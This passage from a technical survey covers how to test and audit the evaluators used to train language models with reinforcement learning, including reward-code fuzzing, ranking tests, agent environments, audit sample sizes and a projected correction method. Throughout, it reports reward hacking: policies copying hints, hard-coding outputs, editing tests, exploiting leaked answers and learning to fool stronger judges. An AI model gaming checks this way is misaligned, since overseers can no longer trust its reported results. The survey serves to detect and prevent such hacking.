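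A task can also ask for an object that is easy to check instead of a judgement that is hard to check. Zouak and colleagues asked for counterexamples to false statements, which a short program could test. Every training statement was false, so the task did not measure whether a model could recognise a true one. A separate test showed that fine-tuning on counterexamples alone, before any reinforcement learning, cut the share of true theorems that the model recognised from 27% to zero.

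A formal proof can verify the reference answer. *RePro* (2026) rewrites mathematics problems, translates them into Lean and keeps only those whose answers an automated prover can prove. Finally, it copies the answer from the proof without further calculation, and discards the problem if that answer is not the quantity the question asks for. The proof doesn't guarantee that the Lean translation matches the original question, and the filter favours problems that the prover can solve.

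Some tasks would lose their purpose if they were rewritten to have an answer that is easy to check. Multiple-choice questions about essays don't test whether a model can write one, and neither do final answers test whether it can write a proof. For proofs in ordinary prose, Shao and colleagues trained a judge instead. To train it, they collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had mathematicians score a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1.

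The table suggests a first choice of evaluator for common kinds of task.

| Task | Evaluator to try first | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| One short answer that is hard to guess | Answer checker | Correct answers in unusual forms, and the reference answers |
| Sets, intervals or long expressions | Answer checker, with a judge for what it rejects | Equivalent forms and meaningless responses |
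| A program | Visible and hidden tests | Hard-coded outputs and rare inputs |
| One object that must meet stated conditions | A program that tests every condition | Objects that fail just one condition |
| Changes to files or a database | End-state check | Side effects, edited tests and an agent that does nothing |
| A formal proof | Lean | Whether the formal statement matches the problem |
| Free text with a reference answer | Judge that sees the question and the reference | Empty responses and stock phrases |
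| Free text without a reference answer | Rubric and a strong judge | Padding, and overall quality without the rubric |

### Fuzzing the reward code

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of awkward inputs to find those it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to reward code without training a language model. Ray wrote faulty and strict checkers for arithmetic, programming and tool calls (structured messages in which a model names a tool and its inputs). A generator then produced responses with known faults, such as two contradictory answers, a tool call with the wrong inputs, or code that prints the expected result instead of returning it. Any response that the faulty checker accepts and the strict one rejects shows where the faulty checker may need repair.

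Adding the repairs one at a time showed which mattered most:

| Task | Wrong responses accepted at first | Most effective repair | Accepted after all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 of 120 | Require a marked final answer (100 down to 28) | 0 |
| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | Check the values of the inputs (374 down to 187) | 0 |
| Programming | 55 of 100 | Ignore printed text and check returned values (55 down to 26) | 0 |

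The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ray planted the faults and wrote the strict checkers to catch them. The tests on existing software are more informative. Given 100 arithmetic responses, 60 of them wrong, math-verify accepted 10 of the wrong ones. In all 10, the right value appeared somewhere in the text but was not marked as the final answer. A stricter checker built on SymPy accepted none of the 60. Ray presents this as a trade-off, since the stricter checker could parse only 76 of the responses and math-verify could parse 90. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct responses, so strictness caused no correct response to be rejected in this test, but it might with real responses, which come in more forms.

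A third program, which checks the structure of tool calls, rejected all 80 faulty calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. This is another reason to count parsing failures separately from rejections.

Exploits were also easy to find without access to the reward code. A search that tried ready-made responses, using only their scores, found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 trials on arithmetic, and in all 100 on tool calls. The experiments ran on an ordinary computer, so fuzzing mainly takes time to write the cases. Equivalent rewrites, like those Xin used, complement these cases by finding correct answers that the checker rejects.

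### Testing whether the evaluator ranks responses correctly

GRPO compares responses within a group, so an evaluator's ranking matters more than its exact scores. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested evaluators' rankings before training, then checked whether the results predicted what happened in training. In its task, a program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a model has to explain which features determined the decision. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so the researchers could calculate the right explanation for every request, which gave them an exact oracle score.

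They generated explanations of known quality for 60 requests. Some explanations were faithful, some were incomplete, and some included irrelevant features. For each flawed evaluator, they measured the selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. They also recorded whether its scores were too high or too low on average. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each evaluator for 150 steps, starting from an oracle score of 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

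| Evaluator | Selection error | Scores on average | Oracle score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | too high | 0.714 |
| Checks that the named features are enough to determine the decision | 0.208 | too high | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks that no relevant feature is missing | 0.132 | too high | 0.692 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | too low | 0.678 and 0.648 |

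Two of the evaluators did not penalize irrelevant features, and the policy learned to name more of them. One response late in training listed eight features when only three determined the decision.

The evaluator that checked only the decision had the largest selection error but did the least damage of the four flawed ones. Almost every response got the decision right, so the scores tied and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Ties stop learning, which is less harmful than training the model toward worse responses, as reversed rankings do. A developer therefore needs to know how often scores tie, and can measure this in a short trial run.

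Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that developers who have to choose use an evaluator that scores too low rather than too high. Their results only partly support this, because the evaluator that misread features scored too low, yet training with it ended about as badly as with any other. In a second implementation, an evaluator that checked only whether the named features were sufficient reduced the final oracle score in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. The test before training seems to predict the kind of harm better than the amount of harm.

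A learned judge also did well on the ranking test, with a selection error of 0.09. In a single run, the policy trained on it finished at 0.865, level with the average for the exact evaluator. To use the test elsewhere, a developer needs pairs of responses where the better one is known, which can be made, for example, by damaging correct responses in controlled ways.

### Testing an agent's surroundings

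An agent can often reach files or tools that the checker's designer never considered. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training groups of agents in 147 environments. The reward hacks it lists include leaked reference answers, solutions that agents could recover from the environment, and lookup tables. It also lists tasks on which a constant answer earns some reward. A developer can catch the simplest cases by submitting a blank response, a constant answer and the reference solution to the checker before running any model.

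Other faults take a more determined search to find. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes repeated rounds in which agents tried to exploit each environment and the developers repaired the faults this exposed. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, confirmed suspected exploits by running them, a sensible precaution because one language-model judge detected malicious patches with only 55.4% accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, an automated loop in Rajan's audit repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. They also cite a study of tool-using agents in which stronger graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

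### How many responses to check

A policy may produce responses that nobody thought to include in the tests run before training, so the developer also needs to compare the evaluator's scores with oracle scores on the policy's own outputs.

An expert judged Zouak and colleagues' 177 counterexamples by hand. They had first tried testing the checkers' code but gave up because many checkers used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory yet worked on the cases that arose.

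The reader disagreed with four verdicts. The checker had accepted one object that did not contradict the statement's conclusion and another that was malformed. One disputed rejection resulted from misleading instructions about how to type a matrix. In the other, the supposedly false statement was true, and the model had correctly declined to give a counterexample. Reading the decisions therefore revealed faults in the prompt and the dataset that testing the checker's code could have missed.

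Two errors in 101 acceptances is a rate of 2%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The expert was also one of the paper's authors, and nobody repeated the work.

A larger sample gives a tighter bound. Suppose a developer checks 300 randomly chosen accepted responses and finds none wrong. If a share w of all accepted responses were wrong, the probability of this result would be

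(1 − w)^300,

which falls to 5% when w is about 0.01. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of accepted responses are wrong. With n responses and no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 responses.

The calculation assumes independent responses, and several responses to one question are not independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measures how strongly a checker's errors cluster within a group, and Gupta and Joshi give the correlation as 0.53 for groups of eight. The standard adjustment from survey sampling divides the sample size by

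1 + (8 − 1) × 0.53 = 4.7.

By that estimate, 300 responses drawn in whole groups of eight give about as much information as 64 independent ones, so the bound rises from 1% to nearly 5%. Drawing one response per question avoids this loss.

The bound also holds only for one policy at one moment. In the experiment by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, the policy began to exploit the tuned judge around step 450, so finding no problems in a sample from step 400 would have given false reassurance. Repeated audits take a lot of time if people do them. At five minutes per response, checking 300 responses takes 25 hours, and doing this at ten checkpoints takes 250 hours.

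A stronger model can do the work faster, but the bound depends on its accuracy. If it overlooks one wrong response in five, the 1% bound becomes 1.25%. The bound could be much higher if the policy has learned to fool the stronger model too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained on reasoning judges produced responses that also fooled the more trusted judge used to assess them.

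Random samples often miss rare exploits. If one accepted response in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no wrong responses. A second sample is worth adding, drawn from suspicious responses such as the shortest ones or those with a newly common opening. It can reveal an exploit's trigger early, but it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate because it isn't random.

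### What the training record cannot reveal

Developers need audits because they can't be sure of detecting false positives from the training logs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that the logs would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Longer logs don't help, because the same scores lead to the same updates and, with the same random choices, to the same later responses.

The same argument applies to repairs. Suppose a method uses the record to make certain accepted responses less likely. This helps if those responses are wrong, but the record would be identical if they were right and the other accepted responses were wrong, in which case the method would do harm. Penalties for drifting too far from the original model have the same limitation.

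The proof is about guarantees, so useful warning signs can still exist. For example, a developer who knows that a single character cannot answer a geometry problem has information about correctness that the scores don't contain. The proof assumes that the evaluator never rejects a correct response, but dropping this assumption makes the problem harder.

### Correcting the update with audited labels

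The same paper proposes projected audit correction, which uses labels for some of the accepted responses to steer the whole policy. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts and the evaluator scores the responses. From the scores, the training code estimates g, the change in the weights that raises the acceptance rate fastest.
2. An oracle labels a random share ρ of the accepted responses. Each wrong one counts 1/ρ times, to represent those that nobody checked.
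3. From these labels, the code estimates h, the change in the weights that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest.
4. The code removes the part of h that points along g, which leaves v = h − (g·h / g·g) g.
5. The policy takes its ordinary GRPO step and then a small step in the direction opposite to v.

Step 4 keeps correct responses from becoming less likely. Suppose a model has two weights, with g = (3, 0) and h = (1, 1). Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so the direction that favours correct responses is g − h = (2, −1). A small step against h lowers the probability of errors by 2 units, but it also lowers the probability of correct responses by 1. Removing the part of h that lies along g leaves v = (0, 1). A step against v lowers the probability of errors by 1 unit and raises the probability of correct responses by 1, so the acceptance rate stays the same.

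The researchers tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The checker checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model had already learned from examples both to solve the task and to copy the hint. Results are averages over five runs.

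| Training | Accepted | Correct | Responses audited per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 30.5% | – |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0 |
| With projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| With projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses preserved nearly all of the benefit. The projection in step 4 contributed less than the theory might suggest. Without it, the model still ended at 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter audited. The projection did make the model improve faster. After five rounds, the model was 85.0% correct on a separate set of prompts with the projection and 65.6% without it.

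This was an easy test for an audit because one obvious mistake was common from the start. If errors are rare, a small audit finds only a few, each with a large weight, so the estimate of h becomes noisy.

The language-model experiment also leaves out a simpler remedy, giving audited errors a score of 0. *MiMo-V2.6* uses a version of this at much larger scale. An automated grader sets the reward of confirmed hacks to 0 before the training code calculates the advantages, and developers use separate audits of agents' actions to repair the environments. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of the total throughout training, but this figure excludes any the grader missed.

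### Matching the remedy to the error

Gupta and Joshi found that developers had tested almost all remedies against a single kind of error. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models. A developer should therefore find out which errors an evaluator makes before choosing a remedy.

Wrong reference answers need to be replaced, because adjusting the update for known error rates did not help with them. Weak test suites need better tests, and a few suites may produce many of the false positives. In Zhang's experiment, repairing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of them. If a judge accepts stock phrases, training it further can help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, fine-tuning a judge on phrases known to fool it cut the average number of false positives in a training run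 from 655 to 42, although a new search still found phrases that fooled it. Occasional oracle scoring can help a stalled policy improve again, and combining rules with a judge recovers correct answers that the rules reject, but neither removes the judge's own false positives.

Part of the difficulty in comparing remedies is that papers leave out details. Gupta and Joshi propose that studies report the following:

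- **Evaluator:** its name, version, extraction settings and the share of responses it can process, with the same details for whatever grades the final benchmark.
- **Errors:** false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, whether the errors are random or systematic, and the results of attempts to fool any judge.
- **Training:** an oracle score alongside the reward, results from the final checkpoint as well as the best one, accuracy over one and several attempts, and the variation between runs.
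- **Benchmarks:** more than one model family, control runs with random and format-only rewards, problems newer than the model, and results for each category.
- **Rewards without reference answers:** the share of rewards that were right, as well as the share of majority answers.
- **Data:** an audit of the reference answers, and published verdicts and code.

Measuring the judge's errors at the start and end of training would show whether the policy had learned to exploit it. Reporting results from the final checkpoint would reveal any collapse that followed a good early result.

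### Retry loops and training need different evaluators

In a retry loop the weights don't change, so a false positive spoils one answer and has no effect on the next task. Suppose a model keeps making independent attempts until the evaluator accepts one. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the share of returned answers that are correct is

p(1 − n) / (p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f),

where f is the false-positive rate and n the false-negative rate. Take a model that is right 25% of the time and the two evaluators that Cai and colleagues measured. With the judge (f = 0.336, n = 0.162), the loop stops after 2.2 attempts on average, but only 45% of the returned answers are correct. With the rule-based checker (f = 0, n = 0.104), it takes 4.5 attempts and every returned answer is correct. Allowing more attempts doesn't help the judge, because a wrong acceptance has already ended the loop.

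A retry loop therefore needs, above all, an evaluator with a low false-positive rate. False negatives mostly lead to extra attempts, but in a loop with written reflection, such as Reflexion, they can also produce misleading notes.

For training, a developer should accept slightly lower accuracy on ordinary responses if that removes an error the policy can easily repeat. Gupta and Joshi point out that some researchers advise maximising precision and others Youden's J. J is a reasonable guide if errors are random, though avoiding false positives deserves extra weight when the problems are hard. Neither measure is enough if the policy can learn to write responses that trigger an error, because an error that affects 0.1% of responses at the start may affect nearly all of them later.

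Some retry loops need the same caution as training. If a system saves its notes for other tasks, or later trains on the attempts the evaluator accepted, one false positive can affect many later answers.
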